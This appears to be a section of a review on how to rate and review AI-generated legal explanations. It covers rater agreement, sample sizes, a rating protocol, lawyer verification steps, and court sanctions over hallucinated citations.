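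The table adds three studies to those already described. In *From Benchmarking to Reasoning* (2026), law students marked errors in 480 texts about Vietnamese law. In *Semantic Evaluation of Legal Essay Reasoning with Transfer-Learned LLMs*, Yu and Shao had law students choose between answers from versions of a small Taiwanese model, including four fine-tuned versions. *A Two-Phase Stability Study of LLM Judges and Bar Council Examiners* (2026) covers Thai bar exam essays, and the overall alpha given here for it is the one Nagl reports.

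| Study | Raters | What they judged | Agreement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nigam and colleagues, GPT-3.5 explanations | Three legal experts | Clarity; linking | Fleiss' κ 0.64; 0.70 |
| Nair and Anish | Three advocates | Clarity; linking; usefulness | Fleiss' κ 0.66; 0.70; 0.63 |
| Lee and colleagues | Two groups of lawyers | Issues in 44 cases | α 0.87 |
| *From Benchmarking to Reasoning* | Two law students per text | Nine kinds of error | Cohen's κ 0.72 |
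| Yu and Shao | Eight law students | The better of two answers | α 0.58 |
| *A Two-Phase Stability Study of LLM Judges and Bar Council Examiners* | Three examiners | 15 exam essays | α 0.36 |

The figure is highest for the most specific questions, namely whether an answer covers an issue and decides it correctly. A German mock exam described by Nagl also suggests that structure helps. On an 18-point scale, graders' marks for the same script were spread over 5.25 points without a marking scheme and 2.94 points with one.

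The Thai result shows why a low agreement figure needs investigation. Three of the 15 essays caused most of the disagreement because the examiners had no rule for grading them, a problem that more careful reading would not have solved. Without those three essays, alpha was 0.73.

Agreement statistics are also hard to interpret when nearly all scores are the same. In *Explainable Statute Prediction via Attention-based Model and LLM Prompting* (2025), raters of generated explanations agreed 83.7% of the time, but kappa was only 0.31, which implies that they would have agreed on about 76% of the ratings by chance. *From Judgments to Issues* (2026) had the same problem and relied on Gwet's AC2, which estimates chance agreement differently and never fell below 0.93. But if almost every text is good, even a high AC2 is weak evidence that the raters would recognise a bad one, so a study should publish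 the table of scores along with the statistic.

Adding raters makes an average more stable. If one rater's scores have reliability *r*, and the raters' errors are independent, the average of *k* raters has reliability

R = k · r / (1 + (k − 1) · r)

Nagl cites a 1968 study in which 17 American law professors graded the same essays. The reliability was 0.58 for one professor and 0.96 for the average of all 17, as the Spearman-Brown formula predicts. By the same formula, two professors would have reached 0.73 and three 0.81, so adding a second rater improves reliability more than adding any later one.

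### Who rates, and under what conditions

Blinding means that raters do not know which model wrote a text or how it scored on other measures. The PredEx rater was a co-author, and Nigam and colleagues do not describe blinding. Style can still sway a blinded rater. Nagl reports that law exam grades rise with length and legal jargon, and a model trained on judgments can easily produce both. Blinding may also fail if one model's texts have a recognisable pattern, such as looping, so it helps to mix texts from several models in random order.

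Raters should also work independently, because they tend to move towards a grade they have already seen. For the same reason, a team should calculate agreement before any discussion. In the Vietnamese study, two students marked each text separately, and the group then settled their differences in a session led by the lead researcher.

Law students are cheaper and easier to recruit than practitioners. The advocates in *Vichara* had seven to eight years of experience, while Yu and Shao list their reliance on students as a limitation. None of these studies had students and practitioners rate the same generated explanations, so it is unknown how much is lost by using students. The closest evidence in Nagl's survey comes from a small set of German public-law exam scripts, where assistants' grades agreed closely with the instructor's (weighted kappa 0.91). This suggests less senior raters can apply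 a marking scheme, but it doesn't show that they would notice a subtly misused precedent.

Yu and Shao's results also show the risk of relying on one senior rater to choose a model. A law professor who marked answers to four questions placed one fine-tuned model, V2, above another, V4. The eight students, who compared answers to ten questions, ranked V4 first. The questions and the method differed, so the results don't show who was right.

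Time pressure is probably a bigger problem than seniority. In another exercise, Yu and Shao asked each participant to score 15 answers in about an hour to keep them focused. That leaves four minutes per answer, which is enough to judge the writing but rarely enough to look up several precedents. By contrast, the two experts who annotated hallucinations for *LexAgentHallu* (2026) each worked four to six hours a day for 21 days, or 170 to 250 hours between them. None of these studies measured whether accuracy fell as raters tired. Exam boards check for this in high-stakes exams by giving markers some scripts with known scores, and researchers could do the same with texts containing known errors.

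Costs vary widely. Adhikary and colleagues allocated 94 rupees, about one US dollar, for each document in their collection, and the total of 152,562 rupees used up the project's budget. *LexRubric* (2026) paid each expert $44.10 to $73.50 per question to write a reference answer and rubric, with three experts on each question. At those rates, rubrics for 150 cases would cost roughly $20,000 to $33,000 before anyone rated a model's answer. Hu and colleagues call this dependence on expert-written rubrics a main obstacle to larger legal evaluations.

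### How much 50 ratings can show

The published PredEx counts make it possible to estimate how far chance could account for the gap between the base model's average of 3.06 and the fine-tuned model's 2.84. The variance of the ratings is 0.874 for the base model and 0.994 for the fine-tuned one. If the two sets of 50 are independent, the standard error of the gap is

√(0.874/50 + 0.994/50) = 0.193

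and the 95% interval is 0.22 ± 1.96 × 0.193, or about −0.16 to 0.60. The interval includes zero, so the ratings do not establish that fine-tuning made the explanations worse. But even the end most favourable to fine-tuning is a gain of only 0.16 points on a five-point scale, which is no match for the rise in the automatic scores.

The independence assumption is cautious because both models explained the same cases, and a difficult case may lower both ratings. If the two ratings of each case had a correlation of 0.5, the interval would shrink to about −0.05 to 0.49. With a correlation above roughly 0.66, the interval would exclude zero and the decline would be statistically significant. Nigam and colleagues published only the totals for each score, so readers cannot calculate the correlation from the paper. The interval also accounts only for uncertainty from the choice of cases, and a different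 lawyer might have rated the same 50 differently.

A larger sample would have given a clearer result. A study would need about 300 explanations from each model to have an 80% chance of detecting a true gap of 0.22, assuming independent ratings. Small samples also make agreement statistics uncertain. *Legal Experts Disagree With Rationale Extraction Techniques* (2026) compared model judges with an expert on 30 documents and found the confidence intervals too wide to rely on the agreement scores.

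A sample can miss rare failures. If a fraction *p* of all explanations contains a fabricated authority, the chance that a random sample of *n* contains none is (1 − p)^n. If lawyers check 50 explanations and find no fabrication, the true rate could still be nearly 6%, because at p = 0.058 there is a 5% chance of finding none. For 25 explanations, the number per model in *Vichara*, the corresponding rate is about 11%.

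To have a 95% chance of seeing at least one case of a failure that occurs in 2% of explanations, a team needs

n = ln(0.05) / ln(0.98) ≈ 148.3

or 149 explanations. With only 50, the chance is 64%. This assumes that the lawyers recognise every fabrication in the sample. If one lawyer catches 80% of them, the number rises to 186. If two lawyers each catch 80% and miss different ones at random, it falls to 155. In practice both may miss the same convincing citation, so the benefit of a second reader is likely to be smaller.

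### A protocol for rating explanations

The following protocol combines these findings with some choices that no study has tested on generated legal explanations.

1. Draw at least 149 cases at random from outside the training data, and give the raters every output unedited, including empty and looping ones. The number follows from the calculation above, but treating 2% as the rate worth detecting is a judgment, and a court might want a lower one. The case for unedited outputs is strong, since PredEx's cleaning and the zeros in PROSLEX show how much editing or averaging can hide.

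2. Give each rater the full case file, a record of which part the model received, and access to a legal database. Raters can't reliably identify an invented or misused authority without the source. They should open every cited authority, and the team should set aside enough time for this. How much time is enough is a judgment.

3. Use at least two raters who work alone, do not know which model wrote each text, and see the texts in random order. Research on exam grading supports independent work and a second rater. Choosing practising lawyers over students is a judgment, and so is the precaution of mixing in a few texts with known errors to check whether the raters' attention declines.

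4. Ask for yes-or-no flags before the quality score. There should be separate flags for fabricated authorities, misused authorities, invented facts, truncation and repetition, and the rater should quote the passage or describe what is missing. The rater then gives a quality score from 1 to 5. Evidence from other kinds of grading suggests that people agree better on yes-or-no questions than on fine scales. Putting the flags first is a judgment, intended to make raters check the sources before they form an overall impression.

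5. Report the number of texts with each flag beside the quality scores, and never subtract flags from the score. The report should include the full distribution of scores, confidence intervals, and agreement before discussion. PROSLEX shows why the distribution is necessary. Publishing both raters' scores for each case would also let other researchers make the paired comparison that PredEx's totals don't allow.

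6. Fix a rule for disagreements before rating begins. If only one rater raises a flag, a third lawyer opens the source and decides, because the majority can be wrong about whether a case exists. If the quality scores differ by one point, the team averages them. If they differ by two or more, the third lawyer rates the text without seeing the earlier scores, and the team uses the middle score. If the guidelines don't cover the point, the team records it as unresolved and corrects the guidelines for every text.

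The Thai essays support the last part of that rule. Adhikary and colleagues based their threshold on evidence. They had a senior expert review 50 pairs of annotations to find out when differences needed a decision, and about 37% of their cases then went to that expert. The protocol's two-point threshold is a judgment that a similar pilot could test.

If each reading takes 20 minutes, which is optimistic for a text with several precedents, two lawyers would need about 100 hours in total to each read 149 explanations from one model. A team that doesn't have that much time could have both lawyers check the flags on every text but score the quality of only a random quarter. The quality estimate would be less precise, but the lawyers would still look for invented law in every text.

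## Lawyer review before a text is used

Reviewing a text before it is used protects the person about to rely on it, whereas rating a sample only measures the model's performance. Even if a sample suggests that fewer than 2% of a model's explanations contain an invented authority, at a rate of 1.9% about 19 of the next 1,000 would still contain one, and rating the sample doesn't identify which ones. A rater can lower the score for an error and leave it in the text, but a reviewer has to correct the error or reject the text.

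### Checking a text step by step

In January 2026 a Florida appeal court that no longer trusted a lawyer's briefs ordered him to file a copy of every case he had cited and highlight the passage that supported each point (Judge Rothstein-Youakim, *Capital Standard v. U.S. Bank National Association*, 2026). The same check makes a good core for reviewing a generated explanation. A full review has six steps.

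1. Confirm that each authority exists by entering its reference in a legal database and comparing the names, court and year. A general web search is not enough. A British Crown prosecutor cited an invented case in the High Court, and it apparently came from an AI answer to an internet search, according to a Guardian report quoted by guestposter (2026), in *AI ‘hallucinations’ in court?*. A word search in a legal database can mislead too, because courts now name fake cases in the rulings that condemn them. UNC Law Library's *Handling Hallucinations* (2026) describes a notice that the database Lexis is adding to such rulings. Software can do this step well if its collection is complete.

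2. Open the authority and find the passage that is supposed to support the point. Software can fetch the text and suggest a passage. The lawyer should read enough around it to see whether the court was deciding the point or repeating one side's argument.

3. Compare the source with what the explanation says about it. Software can search for a quotation word for word, but a paraphrase needs a lawyer's judgment. Linna and Linna (2025), in *Judicial Requirements for Generative AI in Legal Reasoning*, add two harder questions. One is whether the passage belongs to the binding part of the decision, which courts do not label. The other is whether the facts of the two cases are alike in the ways that matter legally.

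4. Check that the authority is still good law. A citator, a tool that lists later decisions on a case, can flag one that a higher court has overruled, but the lawyer has to see whether the overruling affects the point in question. For a statute, the lawyer needs the version in force when the events happened and any transitional rules.

5. Compare every fact with the case file. Software can match names, dates and sums of money to pages in the file. It may not notice that the model has turned a party's allegation into a finding.

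6. Check that the text is complete. The stop reason and a record of how much of the file the model received will reveal most cuts, and a program can flag loops. The lawyer still has to look for a missing exception or a decision that favours the other side. An explanation can pass the first five steps and omit the precedent that defeats it.

Software can do much of the last step, so a firm could run that part first and reject a truncated or looping text before a lawyer reviews it.

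### What the rules require

The American Bar Association's Formal Opinion 512, from July 2024, explains how its model rules of conduct for lawyers apply to generative AI. A lawyer who relies on a tool's output without an appropriate degree of independent verification could breach the duty of competence, according to the text quoted in Vaquill's *ABA Formal Opinion 512*. How much checking is appropriate depends on the tool and the task. A tool designed for legal work may need less, particularly if the lawyer has used it before and has reason to trust it, according to LawSites' *In First Ethics Ruling on Gen AI* (2024).

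A Pennsylvania case from January 2026 is a reason to be careful with that allowance. A motion contained eight fake citations that came from a leading commercial legal research tool, according to Mealey's *Lawyer Hit With $4,000 Sanction For AI's Fake Cites* (2026).

The leading English decision is the High Court's *Ayinde v London Borough of Haringey* (2025), which dealt with two lawyers who had cited fictitious cases in separate proceedings. Under the ruling, as summarised in Hill Dickinson's *The use of AI and Professional Responsibilities* (2025), lawyers have a professional duty to check the accuracy of AI research before they use it in their work. The court decided against contempt proceedings, but according to New Law Journal's *Hazards of gen AI & fictitious cases* (2025), it said that law firm partners and heads of chambers (the groups in which barristers practise) must take "practical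 and effective measures" to make sure everyone understands these duties.

Under an amendment to Florida's court rules, in effect since 15 June 2026, anyone who signs a court filing represents that "the legal authorities identified exist and are accurately cited". The wording covers misused authorities as well as fabricated ones. Rothstein-Youakim writes that the amendment only made explicit what a signature already meant.

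A lawyer cannot delegate this responsibility. At a minimum, supervising lawyers should read and understand every pleading and check its citations, according to the US District Court's April order in *Hill v. Workday* (2026). In *Kevin Leiske et al. v. Robert Gregory Kidd et al.* (2026), Vice Chancellor Will of Delaware likewise held that a lawyer can't meet the duty by relying on a paralegal, much less on an AI program.

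### Where review failed

The Florida court found 46 hallucinations in two briefs, 31 in the amended opening brief and 15 in the reply. Most were real cases that did not support the point they were cited for. The lawyer had cited *Miami Country Day School v. Bakst* on the rights of people who buy property in good faith, but that case is about whether a houseboat qualified for a homestead exemption. He had also cited *Maciejewski v. Holland* on ratification, the later approval of a transaction, but the word does not appear in that two-page opinion.

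In its answer, the opposing bank pointed out two of the misused cases, but the lawyer's reply added new errors, including a nonexistent case, *Board of Regents v. Wilson*. That is the only invented case named in the opinion. Checking only whether each case exists would therefore have missed at least 31 of the 46 errors, and probably nearly all of them.

The lawyer did not respond to the court's order for more than a month. The court fined him $1,500, ordered him to pay the bank's costs of answering the brief, and referred him to the Florida Bar. The fine was mild compared with others listed in the opinion, which go up to $15,000. The opinion also lists a fee award of $55,597 in Alabama.

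In *Leiske*, someone had been assigned to check the citations, but the review failed. The plaintiffs' lawyer filed a brief on 22 January 2026, and within five days the other side had identified invented citations and quotations. The next day he filed a corrected version that removed the quotation marks but kept the false descriptions of the cases. It still cited *Perconti v. Thornton Oil Corp.* for the idea that the people who run a company almost always share its financial interests, although that case is about using company money for personal benefit.

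Brinsa (2026) reports in *Fake Law Doesn't Need a Fake Case* that the lawyer chaired his firm's AI subcommittee. He had given the citation check to a junior lawyer and a paralegal, and he filed the brief without verifying the authorities himself. The firm's policy required an experienced lawyer to review AI output, and more than 200 employees had completed its training. In November the judge ordered him to pay $2,500 and spared the firm because of those safeguards. The policy was sensible but could not help when the person responsible did not follow it. The correction needed the same review as the original, starting with opening *Perconti*.

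A review can also fail for lack of time. In another Delaware ruling, from November 2026, a federal magistrate judge found that three lawyers had broken professional conduct rules over a brief with AI-generated authorities. The judge imposed $3,000 sanctions on two of them but spared the local counsel, a lawyer based near the court who files for colleagues from elsewhere. The local counsel said he had received the filing at the last minute but took responsibility for its errors, according to Law360's *2 Attys Fined For AI Citation Errors But Local Counsel Spared*.

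The order of the US District Court for the Eastern District of Pennsylvania (2026) describes a similar failure, in which a senior New York lawyer had not read the cases cited in a memorandum but asked local counsel to sign and file it. Local counsel did so without checking the cases either, and the judge's staff found the errors. If the drafting lawyer had to send highlighted copies of the cases with the draft, local counsel could at least see whether anyone had opened them.

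### What the case counts show

Damien Charlotin, who teaches legal data analysis in Paris, keeps the best-known database of court decisions about such errors. It held 2,334 cases on 23 November 2026, according to *Meet the researcher tracking hallucinations in legal filings* (Robert, 2026). New cases fell from 462 in the first quarter of 2026 to 435 in the second and 376 in the third. The fourth quarter had 117 by 23 November. *100 UK AI Hallucination Cases & Fake Citations Tracker* (Lee, 2026) reports that a barrister's tracker for the United Kingdom reached 100 suspected and confirmed cases in October.

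Charlotin attributes most of the decline to better models and tools. He also thinks hallucinations are not a major problem overall and that there are relatively few cases. The decline is probably real, but the latest counts partly reflect how people used older models, because a ruling can come long after the filing. The Florida court, for example, documented the errors in January and published its decision in August.

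These cases provide very little evidence about fine-tuned research models such as INLegalLlama, because no ruling described here involved a small model fine-tuned on judgments. People who filed hallucinated material had most often used chatbots, according to AFP's *Courts cracking down on error-strewn AI-assisted legal briefs* (2026). The tools in the rulings above included a commercial research service and, in *Leiske*, the AI search product Perplexity Enterprise.

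The database also includes only errors that someone caught and a court then discussed. Nobody can calculate an error rate from its 2,334 cases without knowing how many filings used AI. Misused authorities are especially likely to be missing because they are harder to spot than invented cases, as a federal appeal court quoted in the Florida opinion also warns. In February 2026, another federal appeal court observed that the problem now often involves false quotations or false statements of law (Calvert, 2026, *A Ceaseless Struggle*). A falling count could therefore mean that models invent fewer cases while misused ones go undetected.

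### How well lawyers catch errors

The rulings show what can happen when nobody reviews a text properly, but not what share of errors a careful lawyer would catch or how long the review would take.

An experiment could measure how well lawyers catch errors in generated explanations and how long the review takes. Researchers could insert invented cases, reversed holdings and missing exceptions into the explanations, then randomly assign practising lawyers to check them with or without a fixed procedure. They would record the errors found, the correct passages wrongly flagged and the minutes spent. Another group would write explanations without AI, to show whether checking a generated draft saves time.

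Most research on legal language models has not focused on lawyers' review of generated text. Kelsall, Tan and colleagues (2025) reviewed 140 papers in *A rapid evidence review of evaluation techniques for large language models* and concluded that studies often overlook the professional setting in which lawyers would use a tool. Of the studies on judgment prediction, 23 (96%) had the model choose a label, and only five had it generate text.

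The indirect evidence is mixed. In *Leiske*, opposing lawyers found the errors within days, and in Florida the judges documented 46 errors. But the lawyers and judges had good reason to be suspicious, and we know about their checks only because they found something. The PredEx commentary on the sugar case is less encouraging, since it misses an error and contains misplaced praise.

### Reviewers who trust fluent text

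That commentary illustrates the first serious objection to relying on review, which is that lawyers may trust a fluent explanation too readily. Knowing about the problem is not enough protection. A reporter who covered AI lost his job in 2026 for publishing quotations that an AI had invented, according to Axios' *AI is still getting things wrong, more confidently than ever* (2026).

Even a good reviewer leaves some risk. Suppose an explanation cites ten authorities and each has a 2% chance of being wrong, independently of the others. The chance of at least one error is

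1 − 0.98¹⁰ ≈ 18%

If the lawyer catches 80% of the errors, each authority has a 0.4% chance of being wrong after review. That is a large improvement, but about 4% of reviewed explanations would still contain at least one wrong authority.

The best way to prevent cursory review is to make reviewers attach the supporting passage for every authority. They then can't rely on a general impression, and a colleague can quickly see where a passage is missing. Someone still has to check the attachments, however. Axios cites a March 2026 paper in which service workers didn't validate AI output mainly because no one was paying attention to the errors.

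The threat of punishment does not always stop lawyers from citing invented cases. After a lawyer in Alabama learned that he had cited an invented precedent, he promised not to do it again, then cited nonexistent cases at the end of the next sentence, according to Scientific American's *AI keeps inventing fake cases. Lawyers keep citing them*.

### Checking can use up the time saved

Axios also reports that double-checking can consume the hours a tool saves. If a lawyer needs *T* minutes to write an explanation by hand, *g* minutes to generate one, and *c* minutes to check each of its *n* authorities, then

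time saved = T − g − n · c

If *T* is 180 minutes, *g* is 10 and *c* is 15 (all invented figures), using the model saves the lawyer 50 minutes on a text with eight authorities. With twelve authorities, it takes 10 minutes longer than writing by hand.

This objection is partly right, but the comparison may make review look worse than it is. A lawyer who writes by hand also has to read the authorities. The Florida opinion quotes a California court that called this a fundamental duty, and the duty does not depend on who or what wrote the draft. The comparison is fair only if the 180 minutes include that reading. Otherwise, part of the apparent saving comes from skipping work that the rules have always required.

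The objection is much stronger against a weak model. The fine-tuned PredEx model predicted 52% of outcomes correctly, so a lawyer would have to read almost two explanations on average to find one that even supported the right outcome. No checking procedure makes that efficient, so such a model should not reach the review stage.

### People who cannot pay for review

People without lawyers have the most to gain from a free explanation, but they are the least able to check it. The Guardian report found that most AI-related errors in British courts in 2026 came from people representing themselves, often in employment tribunals.

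Two Florida appeal courts have responded by barring self-represented litigants from certain future filings unless a member of the Florida Bar signs them, according to RumbergerKirk's *Sounding Right, Being Wrong*. This protects the court and the other side, but litigants who can't afford a lawyer may be unable to make those filings.

Delaware's Court of Chancery has been more lenient. In *Gupta v. Safko* (2025), it declined to sanction a self-represented plaintiff whose filings appeared to be AI-generated, partly because there was no clear showing of hallucinations, according to the law firm Ropes & Gray's tracker of court decisions. In another case, the court only ordered a plaintiff to certify any future use of generative AI.

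The replies to this objection are weaker than the others. A person without legal training can look up a case in a free database and search it for a quotation, which would catch many invented authorities. It is much harder for them to judge whether a real case supports an argument or whether an exception is missing. A court or legal aid organisation could pay lawyers to review explanations of common problems, such as notice periods for tenants, and then reuse those explanations. This fits Linna and Linna's view that AI currently suits simple, repetitive cases and works best in complex matters as a sparring partner for experts. But a reused explanation can cover only the general law, so someone still has to apply it to the tenant's own facts.

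### How much review better models need

If models rarely make mistakes, checking everything could waste effort that lawyers might spend on other clients. Whether a check is worth doing depends on four quantities. Let *p* be the chance that an authority is wrong, *q* the chance that the check catches the error, *L* the loss if the error remains and *c* the cost of the check. The check pays when

p · q · L > c, or p > c / (q · L)

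In the table, checking one authority is assumed to cost $50 of a lawyer's time and catch 80% of errors. The losses are invented, though the largest is close to the Alabama fee award.

| Use of the explanation | Loss from one bad authority | Error rate above which the check pays |
|---|---|---|
| A lawyer's first look at a new case | $200 | 31% |
| A letter of advice about a small claim | $2,000 | 3.1% |
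| A court filing with a lot at stake | $50,000 | 0.13% |

A lawyer can therefore reasonably skim an explanation used only to decide what to read next, but should open every authority an explanation cites before filing it in court. Formal Opinion 512 likewise ties the amount of review to the tool and the task.

Better models also change which steps need a lawyer. Claude Fable 5.2's rate of invented statute sections in the Thai tests was 0.02%. At that rate, paying a lawyer $50 to confirm that a section exists would be wasteful even for the court filing, and a database lookup can do it for almost nothing. But the leading models in those tests still misapplied correct sections, so the lawyer's time is better spent comparing the source with the argument and looking for what is missing.

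The formula has two weaknesses. A firm may count only its own losses and ignore the much larger harm to a tenant who loses a home because of a bad explanation. The firm also needs an estimate of the error rate *p*, and a developer's published figure may not hold for a different court or type of case. A firm that wants to review less should first have lawyers check a sample of its own texts, record the errors found at each step, and repeat the check whenever the model changes.
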